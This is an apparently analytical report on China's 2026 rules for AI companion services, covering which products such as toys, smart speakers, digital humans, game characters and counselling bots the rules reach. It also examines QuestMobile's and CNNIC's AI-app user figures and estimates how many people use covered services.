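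ByteDance kept its companion business but moved it out of Doubao by sending users to Maoxiang. The lawyer He Qianggao told Economic Observer that an app combining standard AI tools with human-like interaction has to satisfy two regulatory standards with one system of risk controls. He called "physical isolation" the cleanest solution. A compliance researcher quoted by Southern Metropolis Daily also thought ByteDance was probably isolating risk.

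Running Maoxiang as a separate app from Doubao has practical advantages. ByteDance can ask Maoxiang's users for an emergency contact without bothering people who use Doubao to write reports. It can focus Maoxiang's safety assessment on romance, dependence and age checks. If an app store suspends Maoxiang, Doubao stays available. Zhu expects other owners of large assistants to give any emotional service its own app too, with its own reviewers and protections for minors.

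An executive at a leading technology company described an even sharper division to Economic Observer, with companies offering plain tools in China and emotional companionship abroad. That would keep a company's companion business outside the scope of the Measures, but it would also leave Chinese adults with fewer lawful companion services to choose from.

The Measures do not require a second app. A company could keep companions in a closed section of its assistant and check users' age and contacts before letting them in. This would spare users the loss of their history, which harms those who have grown attached. The same executive said that some companies infuriated users just by replacing a character's underlying model with a more capable one, because the character no longer seemed to be the same person. But with a closed section, an app store could act against the whole assistant, so large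 companies have good reason to prefer a separate app.

Moving companion characters to a separate service settles how the rules apply to those characters, but does much less to settle the position of the general assistant. Doubao can still comfort someone every night, and a user can still ask it to speak like a lover. If ByteDance learned that many people were using the main chat this way and kept the features that encourage it, having Maoxiang as a separate service would be a poor defence. It might even count against the company, since it shows that ByteDance knows how to provide the safeguards.

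Newer products will make the division harder to maintain. By October 2026 Tencent was developing a personal agent called Yuanbao Assistant, which DoNews described as part of a wider move from passive answers to proactive, continuous and personalised service. These qualities are useful for tasks such as reminding a user about a hospital appointment. But an assistant that then asks her every day how she is feeling, and remembers her answers, has begun to do what a companion app does.

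## Are toys, smart speakers, robots, digital humans, game characters and counselling bots covered?

Article 2 doesn't specify any device or genre, so a talking toy or a counselling bot is covered only if it meets the same definition as a companion app. Other articles accommodate devices without screens. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 18 lets a provider give the two-hour reminder in conversation instead of a pop-up, and Article 19 lists voice control among the ways to end a session.

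No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on any of the products below, so the degrees of certainty are judgements from the text.

| Product | Covered? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Toy or robot that talks, remembers its owner and offers company | Yes | High |
| Robot pet that only moves and makes animal sounds | No | Moderate |
| Smart speaker used for questions and music | No | Moderate |
| Digital human that presents or sells goods | No | High |
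| Digital human that acts as a friend or partner | Yes | Very high |
| Likeness of a dead relative that a user talks to regularly | Yes | Very high |
| Game character that keeps to the game | No | Moderate |
| Game character that holds an AI-generated romance with the player | Yes | High |
| Counselling bot that supports the same user over time | Yes | Very high |
| Symptom checker | No | High |

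### AI toys and companion robots

Xinhua's *AI-powered toys entering Chinese children's playrooms* (2026) describes a girl in a Shenzhen shop having an unscripted conversation in Mandarin with Fuzozo, a palm-sized plush toy. According to 环球网, the website of the newspaper Global Times, Fuzozo runs on models including Doubao's and can detect emotions, give human-like responses and retain long-term memories. A manager at another toy company told the site that AI toys have moved from offering functions to offering companionship.

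A toy with those features fits Article 2 closely. Its conversation is a service that continues long after the sale, even if the maker objects that it sells goods. Article 6 encourages childcare and companionship for the elderly, which toys and robots are obvious ways to provide. This suggests that such products are both covered and welcome, though their makers are not exempt from any duty.

Many of these toys look like animals or imaginary creatures, but Article 2 requires a service to simulate a natural person. A toy's appearance matters little if it chats like a friend. A robot dog that barks, wags its tail and follows its owner around is harder to fit within the article, because it imitates a dog rather than a person. Fuzozo also murmurs in its own digital dialect, and it would be a hard case if it did nothing else. Dong and Wang's redraft of Article 2 names AI pets but still requires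 the simulation of a natural person, so it would remain unclear whether a pet that never speaks is covered.

Toys for older people also have to be judged case by case. 环球网 describes one that reminds its owner to take medicine, books medical appointments, plays old songs and tells stories from history. These functions are tasks and entertainment, but the toy would become a covered service if it also asked how its owner had slept, remembered the answer and offered comfort.

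A provider needs a guardian's consent for a child under 14, which is harder to obtain with a toy than with an app. Buying the toy is weak evidence of consent, since the buyer may not be the child's guardian. A plush toy also has no sign-up screen, so the maker will probably need a linked phone app to record the child's age, collect a guardian's details and offer the parental controls. Article 17 also requires the provider to audit how it handles minors' data. The ban on virtual relatives for minors applies to toys too, so a toy must not play the role of the child's mother or big sister.

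Toys that makers sell to all ages are harder to manage. 环球网 mentions a plush bag charm that offers young adults emotional companionship and adds friends when two charms touch. Its maker may know the age of the person who registered it but not the age of a younger sibling who uses it. Article 25 requires app stores, but not toy shops, to verify a provider's paperwork, so a toy that connects to the internet without an app could reach customers without anyone checking its safety assessment.

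None of the 2026 toy or device standards identified sets rules for how a toy converses. STC's *China Updates National Standards for Specific Toys and Children's Products* (2025) lists a standard on toy instructions, in force since February 2026, and another on scent games and cosmetics kits. GMT8 Press' *The release of artificial intelligence terminal intelligence grading standards* describes a 2026 series of standards for grading how intelligent AI devices are. The first seven categories in the series include speakers, televisions and headphones but not toys. A device's grade would not determine whether Article 2 covers it.

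The industry ministry's 2026 standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI with a physical body) covers components, whole machines, uses, safety and ethics. Han Kun, which treats children's companion toys as a typical form of embodied AI, thinks a body adds two risks. A robot can hurt someone, so it needs collision protection and an emergency stop. It can also record a home continuously without anyone noticing, and the firm finds that the Personal Information Protection Law lacks practical guidance on that. These risks add to that of emotional dependence, and they arise even when the Measures don't cover the robot's conversation.

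A companion robot may also need an outside ethics review. Trial rules that ten departments issued on 2 April 2026 require expert review of certain human-machine systems with a strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions or health. Han Kun thinks companion robots may fall directly into this group. A company can skip the expert review if another filing or approval procedure already makes ethics a condition. The Measures do not specify whether their safety assessment counts as such a procedure.

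### Does Article 8 ban hardware that simulates intimacy?

Some commentary on AI devices relies on a clause that is not in the Measures. In *别想用软色情做智能体的跳板* (2026), on the business site Huxiu, Chen Yuli writes that Article 8 expressly prohibits obscene or intimacy-simulating content "or hardware functions", and concludes that the Measures shut AI companions with sexual hardware out of the market.

Article 8 has seven items, and none mentions hardware or simulated intimacy. The first bans generating content that spreads obscenity, pornography, gambling or violence. Economic Information Daily's summary of Article 8 contains no hardware ban either.

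A general ban on simulated intimacy would also be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which prohibits virtual partners only for minors. The Measures therefore allow an adult to have a robot partner, as long as its words and images are not pornographic and it does not manipulate the user or foster dependence. Article 8 does not restrict the device itself, though other laws may.

Chen's commercial advice is sounder. A maker that advertises companionship or emotional comfort cannot credibly claim that it only sells hardware. Mistakes also cost a device maker more than an app developer, who can change a character's instructions overnight. The device maker may already have paid for moulds, manufactured the stock and shipped it to shops. But Chen goes too far in suggesting that a human-like appearance alone could bring a device under the Measures, since a device can look human without forming an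 emotional relationship with its user.

### Smart speakers

Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in the north-eastern city of Changchun, has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), a Beijing Review report, describes her as part of a trend of older people finding comfort in AI. She asks the speaker about the weather and what to wear, then thanks it. She has also asked an assistant on her phone about mixing blood pressure tablets with cold medicine and about a house plant's yellowing leaves. Her children cannot always be with her, and she told the magazine that the speaker makes her feel much more at ease.

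She uses the speaker continuously and values it for more than its answers, especially its patience when she repeats a question. But the exchanges in the report are questions and answers, which Article 2 excludes unless they involve continuous emotional interaction. The report doesn't mention the speaker asking about her feelings, consoling her or returning to something personal she said the day before. Her attachment alone is probably not enough, because the service must also contribute something emotional to the interaction. On these facts, the Measures probably don't cover the speaker.

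California's law expressly excludes some voice-controlled devices, but a Chinese maker of smart speakers has to rely on the general exclusion and could lose it through a software update. If the updated speaker greeted a user each morning, asked whether she still felt lonely and adjusted its tone to her reply, it would be offering companionship in the sense of Article 2. The maker would then have to carry out the safety assessment that Article 22 requires for added functions.

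The maker would also have to work out who was speaking. A smart speaker in a living room may hear a grandmother, her daughter and a visiting eight-year-old within an hour, and the Measures give each of them different protections. An account in the daughter's name would do little to tell them apart. But as long as the speaker stays outside the Measures, its maker does not have to give Chen the risk warnings or help that Article 15 requires for elderly users.

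### Digital humans and virtual idols

Digital humans may soon have their own rules. The CAC opened a consultation on draft rules on 3 April 2026, a week before it issued the Measures, and closed it on 6 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. The rules were still a draft on 5 August, when Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, urged their prompt adoption in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026). They do not appear to have been finalised by early December.

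CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) translates the definition of a digital virtual human as a virtual image that exists in a non-physical world and simulates human appearance, with features such as a voice, behaviour, the ability to interact or a personality. Computer graphics, digital image processing or AI can produce it, and software or a real person can control it.

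This test differs from Article 2 in two ways. The figure must look human, which a covered service need not do, and it needs no emotional relationship with anyone. Some products would therefore fall under one set of rules and some under both:

| Example | The Measures | Digital-human draft |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual boyfriend in text only | Yes | No |
| Virtual boyfriend with an animated human face | Yes | Yes |
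| Virtual presenter selling cosmetics | No | Yes |
| Virtual idol whose words come from a human performer | Probably not | Yes |
| AI-run virtual idol that chats privately with a fan for months | Yes | Yes |
| Companion robot with a moulded human face | Yes | Probably not, because its face is physical |

Huang Chunlin, a lawyer who advises retailers on the draft in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* (2026), ranks interactive 3D characters as the most legally complex type of figure when they are based on a real person and controlled by a human performer. Yet such a character may fall outside the Measures, because fans who talk to it are talking to a natural person. If the company replaces the performer with a language model and keeps the same face, the Measures could apply from that day.

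A virtual idol's concert or video is not covered either, because the idol performs for a crowd and does not respond to anyone in particular. Dong and Wang's redraft makes the same distinction.

Where both sets of rules applied, the draft would add duties about identity. Huang explains that the words "digital human" would have to stay visible the whole time the figure is on display, which is stricter than the general notice in Article 18 of the Measures. A company would need a person's separate consent before using sensitive information, such as facial features, to build the figure. If that person later withdrew consent, Han Kun adds, the company would have to deregister the digital human. An actor could therefore end a user's relationship with a companion modelled on the actor by withdrawing consent.

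GDN Online reports that the draft would bar digital humans from offering virtual intimate relationships to anyone under 18, which matches the Measures' rule on minors. The fines that CTILS lists also match those in the Measures. Huang advises retailers to avoid emotional designs that push customers to stay or spend, and not to obstruct customers who want to leave. This advice is sensible even for a virtual shop assistant that the Measures don't cover.

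### Likenesses of dead relatives

Companies can build an imitation of a dead person from images, a synthetic voice, animation and a chatbot. Huang Jinquan, a philosopher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, calls this AI resurrection in *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection*. Huang accepts that it can preserve memories and emotional ties, but warns of lost privacy, emotional dependence and harm to the dignity of the dead. 杨 lists recreations of the deceased among the agent features that the Chinese apps Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended in the summer of 2026.

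Article 2 clearly covers a chatbot that speaks as a user's late husband every evening, because it simulates a natural person and the user comes to it for the relationship. A restored photograph or short film of him would not be covered, since neither can hold a conversation. A single conversation with the chatbot at a memorial service would probably lack the continuity that Article 2 requires.

The draft banned imitating an elderly user's relatives, which would have stopped a widow of 75, but not one of 45, from talking to an imitation of her husband. The final text dropped that ban but still keeps bereaved children from using such services. Article 14 makes no exception for consent, so a 15-year-old may not use a chatbot that plays her dead mother even if her father agrees.

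Services must make clear that the user is dealing with AI, which works against the illusion that some mourners want. The rules on dependence are also difficult to apply, because it is hard to tell dependence from grief. Daily conversations may comfort a user in the month after a funeral but keep them away from living friends if the habit continues three years later.

The Measures also contain no specific rule on whether a company may imitate a particular dead person. The digital-human draft would address this, since according to Han Kun it regulates the use of a dead person's image and other personality interests. An animated likeness would therefore need to satisfy both the Measures and the draft. The draft would not cover a text-only imitation, because it has no human appearance, though it could reproduce the dead person's phrases and private jokes just as closely.

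### Game characters

China's rules, unlike California's, do not expressly exclude characters in video games. Dong and Wang propose that the CAC adopt such an exclusion. Until it does, a game company has to rely on the definition in Article 2.

That should be enough for most characters. An innkeeper who runs on a language model may simulate a person fairly well, with a temper, a past and a way of speaking, but players talk to him for rooms and rumours as part of the game. This is still true if a character cries over a dead comrade, because the emotion is part of the story and not a response to the player's own life.

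Romance games are harder to classify. In a conventional one, writers prepare every line, so the love story is unlikely to count as AI simulating a person. But a character that remembers a player's day at work and comforts her in AI-generated messages is a virtual partner inside a game, and the rules bar providers from offering it to minors. A 16-year-old could therefore play a scripted romance, subject to the ordinary rules on games, but not an AI-generated one with the same character.

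Article 4 suggests that the departments had entertainment in mind. It lists the press and publication authorities, which approve video games in China, among the bodies that share oversight of covered services. Those authorities also oversee publishing, so their inclusion does not show that games are covered, but it does make it harder to argue that a service is exempt just because it is part of a game.

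Read literally, the digital-human draft could cover many more game characters, because its definition fits almost any human-looking character with a voice or behaviour. Huang Chunlin mentions games as a sector where both the draft and the industry's own rules would apply. Permanently labelling every villager in a game as a "digital human" would be absurd, so it would help if the final version addressed games explicitly.

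### Counselling, health and finance bots

Article 2 lists emotional care and support as examples of covered services, so a counselling bot that helps the same person through months of anxiety is clearly covered. Xinhua names mental health support among the established uses of AI companions. A bot that offers one breathing exercise and keeps no record of the user would not meet the continuity requirement.

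The rules exclude health bots that only handle facts, such as a symptom checker that answers questions or a tool that reminds a patient to take insulin. A coaching bot for people with diabetes could be excluded or covered. It remains excluded if it counts carbohydrates and praises good results, but the exclusion no longer applies if a patient comes to talk to it every night about her fear of going blind.

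Article 31 requires covered services in health care and finance to follow their sector's own rules as well as the Measures. It does not bring a symptom checker under the Measures, and health regulation applies to the checker's maker regardless. A counselling company cannot choose between the two regimes by calling its product medical. Chen Bing proposes going further for digital humans, with licences and full auditing for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and financial transactions.

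The overlap will be rarer in finance, because investment bots seldom offer companionship. The risk is that a companion bot starts giving investment tips to a user who trusts it. Han Kun reads Article 8's ban on emotional manipulation as covering investment advice as well as pressure to spend. If the user then suffers a major loss, the provider's crisis duties under Article 13 apply.

Those duties are most awkward in counselling. Alerting a guardian or emergency contact could save a suicidal user's life, but some people talk to a bot because they do not want their family to know, and they may say less once they learn of the rule. A 13-year-old needs a parent's consent to use a counselling bot at all, even when the trouble is at home.

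## What does QuestMobile's figure of 446 million count?

QuestMobile, a Beijing company that sells data on app use, counted 446 million monthly active users of AI apps in March 2026. Most of them use general assistants such as Doubao, so the figure covers a much wider market than the one the Measures govern.

### The month and the category

China Innovation Watch's *China's mobile internet insights for q1* (2026), a newsletter report on QuestMobile's first-quarter data, gives 446 million as the March total for a sector called AIGC (AI-generated content), up 61.7 percent in a year. For "AI-native apps", it gives an average of 413 million over the whole quarter, up from 224 million a year earlier.

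The two labels seem to refer to the same apps, or nearly so. According to the newsletter, men made up 64.6 percent of AI-native users, up 4.5 percentage points, and their number grew by 120 million. Applying those shares to the AIGC totals gives an increase of about 122 million men, while the quarterly averages give about 132 million. QuestMobile's later totals also form a single rising series across both labels.

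An AI-native app is a standalone mobile app built around AI. QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of 2026 excludes the assistants that phone makers build into their devices, according to its note, as reported in 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026). General assistants are the largest group in the category, which also includes apps for school subjects, design and "AI social interaction", the group closest to companion apps.

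QuestMobile's figure of 446 million can't include phone makers' assistants in general, because QuestMobile counts far more users than that for those assistants alone. China Innovation Watch nevertheless describes AIGC as including AI features embedded in smartphones.

### What QuestMobile measures

QuestMobile's *Company Profile* lists databases, awards and clients, but does not explain how the company samples phones, scales up the results or recognises that two phones have the same owner. The clients include Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, which own several of the apps QuestMobile ranks. These relationships don't show that the figures are biased, but the figures would be easier to trust if QuestMobile described its method.

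A "user" in these figures is probably not always a separate person. QuestMobile counted 1.28 billion mobile internet users in March 2026. Percentages in the *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告*, an official report from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), imply only about 1.13 billion internet users in December 2025, even though CNNIC includes anyone aged 6 or over who went online in the previous six months. QuestMobile's total grew only 1.4 percent in a year, so three months of growth cannot explain a gap of about 150 million.

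The most likely explanation is that some people with two phones are counted twice. If AI apps had the same rate of duplication, 446 million users would be about 390 million people. This estimate is rough, because someone with two phones may not use AI on both. The rival firm iResearch openly counts devices, and its *中国移动互联网流量季度报告* (2026) reports 1.462 billion devices a month in the first quarter, more than China's population.

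Since opening an app once a month is enough, someone who asks Doubao for one recipe counts the same as someone who talks to it every night. 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026) gives QuestMobile's averages for September 2026, which show how much the intensity of use varies:

| App | Uses per user in the month | Minutes per user in the month |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 72.0 | 132.5 |
| DeepSeek | 65.9 | 136.7 |
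| Yuanbao | 38.7 | Well below the first two |
| Kimi | 26.2 | Well below the first two |
| Qwen | Under 20 | Well below the first two |

That month, Doubao had less than three times as many users as Qwen but more than nine times as many uses. The average use of Doubao lasted less than two minutes, which suggests many quick questions, though a minority of users could still be talking for hours.

### Growth since 2025

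QuestMobile's figures for the category run as follows:

| Period | Monthly active users | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 287 million | – |
| March 2026 | 446 million | 61.7% |
| April 2026 | 461 million | – |
| May 2026 | 499 million | 85.4% |
| August 2026 | 537 million | 87.5% |
| September 2026 | 546 million | 82.1% |

*QuestMobile 2026全景生态流量秋季报告* (杨, 2026) gives the August figure, and *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) gives the September figure. By September the category had 100 million more users than in March, so the 446 million figure is well out of date as a measure of the market.

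Some of the dates and earlier totals are inconsistent. TechNode (2026) dates the 499 million to May, but *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) gives the same total and growth rate for June. Both figures are unlikely to be identical in consecutive months, so one of the dates is probably wrong. The growth rate for September 2026 also implies about 300 million users a year earlier, not 287 million. QuestMobile may have revised its data or changed the list of apps. Neither discrepancy changes the trend.

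Extending the series back with QuestMobile's older figures would cause a much larger error. 天天值得买's *QuestMobile 2025全域AI应用市场报告* (2026), a repost of a QuestMobile report on March 2025, gives 591 million users for "native apps" that month. It ranks the phone assistants Xiaoyi and Xiaobu just behind DeepSeek, so the category evidently still included phone makers' assistants. Under the later definition, the total for March 2025 was only about 276 million, so comparing 591 million with 446 million would wrongly suggest that the market had shrunk.

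Much of the growth before March 2026 came around the Chinese New Year holiday in February, when companies spent large sums competing for new users. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), a Beijing News report with the data firm Xsignal, describes cash gifts, heavy advertising and campaigns that spread through users' friends. *China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026) also points to holiday promotions by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

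The effect is clearest for Qwen. By Xsignal's count, its monthly users rose from 72 million in January to 322 million in February. They fell to between 170 and 190 million once the promotion ended, then passed 200 million again in June. The total of 446 million is for March, after Qwen's peak.

QuestMobile's totals for the whole category were even higher in April and May, although Qwen's numbers fell back. Some people who came for the cash presumably stayed, while others who stopped opening Qwen may have been using Doubao all along.

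Doubao had 172 million users in September 2025, according to the news site Parameter, which also cites QuestMobile. By May 2026 it had 382 million. That increase of 210 million is almost as large as the growth of the entire category over the same period. Some of Doubao's new users had probably used a rival first, so the figures don't show that it brought in nearly every newcomer to AI apps.

### Overlap between Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek

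In May 2026 Doubao had 382 million monthly users, Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million. These add up to 679 million, but QuestMobile's total for all AI-native apps was 499 million. The total can be smaller than the sum only if QuestMobile counts each person once, however many apps they use. It does the same for companies, publishing "de-duplicated" totals for all the apps of Tencent or Alibaba.

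The surplus of 180 million means that at least 90 million people used more than one of the three apps. Someone who used all three adds two extra entries to the sum, so 90 million such people would be enough to produce the surplus. If nobody used all three, at least 180 million people must have used two.

At most 297 million people used two or more of the three biggest apps in the same month. This is the combined number of Qwen and DeepSeek users, and the overlap would be that large if all of them also used Doubao and none used both Qwen and DeepSeek. The overlap is therefore between 18 and 60 percent of the category's users.

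Adding up the users of separate apps overstates the market, because many people use more than one app and are counted more than once. Provincial regulators would make this error if they added together the user numbers in providers' safety assessments.

The market is also highly concentrated. About 77 percent of AI-native users opened Doubao in May, compared with 33 percent for Qwen and 26 percent for DeepSeek. Doubao ranked sixteenth among all Chinese apps in QuestMobile's half-year list. The messaging app WeChat ranked first, with 1.154 billion users.

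By September Doubao had grown to 419 million users, while Qwen had fallen to 158 million and DeepSeek to 123 million. Doubao kept growing after ByteDance closed the app's user-made agents in July. Its users opened it 6.1 percent less often in September than in June, but the figures don't link that fall to the closure.

Xsignal's count of Doubao users, 528 million in June, is much higher than QuestMobile's. It includes people who use Doubao on the web, whereas QuestMobile's covers only the mobile app. Xsignal has counted around 500 million Doubao users every month since March, so by its count Doubao alone had more users in March than QuestMobile counted in the entire category.

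### AI outside the category

The 446 million leaves out two larger groups of users. The first consists of people who use AI features inside other apps, such as the assistant in the payment app Alipay. The second uses the assistants that phone makers supply. QuestMobile tracks both separately, and CNNIC publishes QuestMobile's figures for the time people spend on each:

| Category | Users, May 2026 | Users, September 2026 | Minutes per user, December 2025 |
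|---|---|---|---|
| AI-native apps | 499 million | 546 million | 143.2 |
| AI features inside other apps | 644 million | 639 million | 34.7 |
| Device makers' assistants | 755 million | 783 million | 5.7 |

The September figures for the three categories add up to almost 2 billion, but China has 1.28 billion mobile users, so many people must be counted in more than one category. QuestMobile also publishes a total for general assistants in every form. It reached 1.157 billion in September, about nine in ten mobile users and more than twice the total for AI-native apps.

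Device makers' assistants have the most users but are used the least, at under six minutes a month, partly because phones now offer AI suggestions unprompted. According to 杨, QuestMobile includes OPPO's suggestion feature, with 115 million users, and a similar one from vivo, with 62 million. The total may therefore include people who never meant to use AI but whose phones suggested a taxi.

For the Measures, AI features inside other apps matter more. 杨 reports that "AI social interaction" reaches people mainly through these features rather than standalone apps. The Measures can cover an AI friend inside a social network, but the 446 million excludes its users. The figure also includes users of design tools and homework apps, so QuestMobile's category is both too narrow and too broad to show how many people use covered services.

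### The official survey

CNNIC estimates that 602 million people, or 42.8 percent of the population, were using generative AI in December 2025, up from the 515 million that China Daily (2025) reported for June. CNNIC takes its figures on minutes of use from QuestMobile, but it estimates the number of users independently, through telephone interviews with people aged 6 and over.

The 602 million is higher than QuestMobile's 446 million for two main reasons. CNNIC includes anyone who has used generative AI in the past six months, so a student who tried a chatbot once in August would still count in December. It also includes every form of the technology, from websites to phone assistants. About 518 million of the people CNNIC counts, or 86.0 percent, used an app. The longer period could plausibly explain most of the gap between that number and QuestMobile's. CNNIC's margin of sampling error,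 0.64 percentage points or about 9 million people, is too small to do so.

For the other two categories, QuestMobile's totals are higher than CNNIC's. Of CNNIC's users, 41.4 percent, or about 249 million people, said they used an assistant built into a device, and 22.8 percent, or about 137 million, said they used AI features inside other apps. QuestMobile's totals are roughly three and nearly five times as high. People can tell an interviewer only about AI use they noticed and remember, while QuestMobile apparently also records brief or automatic use. CNNIC's figures are probably the better guide to deliberate use, which an emotional relationship with a chatbot requires.

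The two sources also differ on the share of users who are male. CNNIC puts it at 50.3 percent, while QuestMobile puts it at 64.6 percent for its AI-native users. The difference in categories explains only part of this gap. Even if every user in CNNIC's survey who did not use an app were female, men would make up only 58.5 percent of those who did. Men may open AI apps in more months of the year, or QuestMobile may misjudge the sex of some phone owners.

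Children could cause a similar problem. CNNIC finds that 26.4 percent of generative AI users are 19 or younger, and its interviewers can ask a child directly. A company that tracks phones may attribute a 10-year-old's chats on their mother's phone to the mother.

CNNIC also asks people what they use AI for, which QuestMobile cannot tell from app openings. The most common use was answering questions, at 76.0 percent, followed by making or editing pictures and video, at 47.8 percent. Entertainment was at 30.1 percent. The published list has no entry for companionship or emotional support, so someone who talks to an AI partner may have chosen "entertainment" or "answering questions".

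## How many people use services that the Measures cover?

No published count matches the definition in Article 2. Most of the 446 million users QuestMobile counts use general assistants, and its category excludes some covered services, such as talking toys and AI friends inside social networks.

Regulators don't have to publish the user numbers in safety assessments, so any outside figure is an estimate. Its size depends mostly on how much of the general assistants it includes:

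| Case | People counted | Monthly users | Share of 446 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Users of dedicated companion apps | 3–6 million | About 1% |
| Middle | The same, plus users of agents in Doubao and Qwen before July 2026 | 17–40 million | 4–9% |
| High | Everyone whose assistant could hold a continuous emotional conversation | 450–600 million | All of it or more |

All three cases leave out toys and AI friends inside other apps, for which there are no reliable user figures.

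### Low case: companion apps

Maoxiang has had between 1 and 2 million monthly users most of the time since its launch in March 2024, with a peak of just over 3 million. Huxiu's *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026) cites these figures from the data firm Diandian.

Xingye's users are harder to count because its owner, MiniMax, reports them together with those of Talkie, the overseas version. The two apps had a combined average of 20.05 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, according to the prospectus for MiniMax's Hong Kong share listing, but that figure includes users outside China.

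Daily figures can be used to roughly separate Xingye's users from Talkie's. Economic Observer cites a May 2026 ranking by the data platform AIGCRank, in which Xingye averaged 301,000 daily users and Maoxiang 257,000. If people open the two apps about equally often, Xingye has about 1.17 times as many monthly users as Maoxiang, or 1.2 to 2.3 million. That would leave roughly nine-tenths of MiniMax's 20 million users on Talkie. The split is approximate because the combined figure is from 2025 and Xingye may have lost users since.

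| Step | Monthly users | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maoxiang | 1.0–2.0 million | Diandian's usual range |
| Xingye | 1.2–2.3 million | Assumption: same ratio of daily to monthly users as Maoxiang |
| All other companion apps | 1.1–2.2 million | Assumption: half as many as the first two together |
| Sum | 3.3–6.5 million | Addition |
| People | 3–6 million | Assumption: a few people use more than one app |

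The assumption about the other apps is the weakest, because their combined number of users is unknown. Xingye was the only similar product ranked above Maoxiang, so Zhumengdao, EVE and the rest each had fewer than 257,000 daily users. Even if together they had as many users as Maoxiang and Xingye combined, the total for all the apps would be at most 8.6 million, still under 2 percent of QuestMobile's 446 million.

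The audience for these apps was probably shrinking before the Measures took effect. Wang Zhiyuan writes in *拿什么养活AI 伴侣？* (2026), a commentary on Huxiu, that Maoxiang reached a million daily users in the first half of 2025 and had lost about three-quarters of them by May 2026. Its monthly downloads on Apple devices also fell, from 2.64 million to 610,000.

After the big assistants closed their agents, some people moved to companion apps. According to TMTPost's *AI恋人，集体失联背后* (2026), guides to moving an AI partner from one app to another spread on the social network Xiaohongshu in July. Some paying Doubao users wrote to the company to demand that it keep the agents rather than give refunds. The low case describes the spring of 2026, so it leaves out anyone who moved to a companion app in July.

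### Middle case: agents in general assistants

The number of people who used agents in Doubao and Qwen is much less certain. Reports from 2024 list more than 8 million user-made agents on Doubao and 26 million monthly users, but the second figure almost certainly covers the whole app, not only people who used agents. The number of agents doesn't show how many people used them either, since one person can create several and never reopen most of them. Doubao's audience has also grown about fifteenfold since those reports.

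Two newer clues give a very rough range. The first is the headline of TMTPost's *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周* (2026), which refers to *qianwan ren* spending a last week with their Doubao companions. The phrase literally means ten million people, but Chinese writers also use it for any very large number of people, so ten million is a weak estimate for the low end of the range.

The second clue is that the average user opened Doubao 6.1 percent less often in September than in June, after ByteDance closed the agents in July. If the closure caused the whole fall, and agent users had opened their agents about as often as the average user opened the app, then about 6.1 percent of Doubao's users had been using agents. TechNode reports that Doubao had about 396 million users in June, so that would be about 24 million people.

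Both assumptions could easily be wrong. People attached to a character probably open it many times a day, in which case fewer of them would account for the same fall. But growth in ordinary use over the summer could have hidden part of the loss.

The middle case then adds up as follows:

- Doubao's agents: 10 to 24 million people, from the two clues.
- Qwen's agents: 4 to 10 million, on the assumption that the same share of its 167 million users had agents (2.6 to 6.1 percent).
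- Companion apps: 3 to 6 million, from the low case.

The total is 17 to 40 million people. It leaves out Yuanbao, which also had agents, but counts people more than once if they used several of these services.

A larger problem is that many agents were tools, such as translators and language tutors, so the number of people with an AI companion was probably nearer the bottom of the range. Nine days before the closure, Wang predicted that removing the agents would hardly affect how many people used Doubao or came back to it. QuestMobile's later figures are consistent with this, since Doubao grew to 419 million users by September.

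### High case: everyone with an assistant

The high case ranges from QuestMobile's 446 million to the official survey's 602 million users of generative AI. QuestMobile's total of more than a billion for assistants in every form includes too much automatic use to be useful here.

Nearly all of these people could talk to an assistant about a divorce every night for a month, but presumably few do. Whether Article 2 covers a service depends on what the service provides, not on every conversation it could hold, so the high case is better understood as the number of people who could have such conversations.

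If even 1% of Doubao's September users had a continuous emotional interaction with its main chat, that would be 4.2 million people, about as many as use all the companion apps combined. If the CAC treated that use as covered, the low case would roughly double. No Chinese survey identified so far measures the actual share.

### How small is a service with 100,000 users?

One of the triggers for a safety assessment is having 100,000 monthly users, which is about 0.02 percent of the 446 million people who use AI apps. Maoxiang has 10 to 20 times as many users as that threshold.

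The alternative threshold of 1 million registered users covers apps of a similar size. MiniMax's prospectus shows that 147.1 million devices had activated Talkie or Xingye by September 2025, about seven for each monthly user. At that ratio, an app with 1 million registrations would have about 136,000 monthly users. A growing app would therefore usually reach the monthly threshold first, while an old app that is losing users could stay above the registration threshold for years. The comparison is loose because activating an app on a device is not the same as registering an account.

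A companion app with 100,000 monthly users can still be too small to survive. The founder who told Economic Observer about closing a companion company in 2025 had about that many users, mostly overseas. Subscriptions roughly covered the cost of advertising for new users, but not the cost of research and staff. A similar app in China would also have to pay for the assessment and the other safeguards.

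### Who uses AI for company?

In the 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center that Xinhua cites, more than 20 percent of minors preferred talking to AI over talking to people.

The survey covered more than 8,500 children, so if the centre had chosen them at random, the margin of error on the 20 percent would be less than one percentage point. But Xinhua does not describe how the centre chose the children, their exact ages or the wording of the question. It is also unclear whether the 20 percent refers to all the children, which would be about 1,700, or only to the just over 60 percent who had used AI, which would be about 1,000. Some children might also have been describing a passing mood rather than a settled preference.

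Multiplying this percentage by a national total would give a misleading estimate of how many children use services that the Measures cover. The official survey implies that about 159 million users of generative AI are 19 or younger, and a fifth of them would be 32 million. But that age group includes some adults, and the percentage measures a preference for talking to AI, not use of a particular kind of service. A child with that preference may be complaining about homework to an ordinary assistant.

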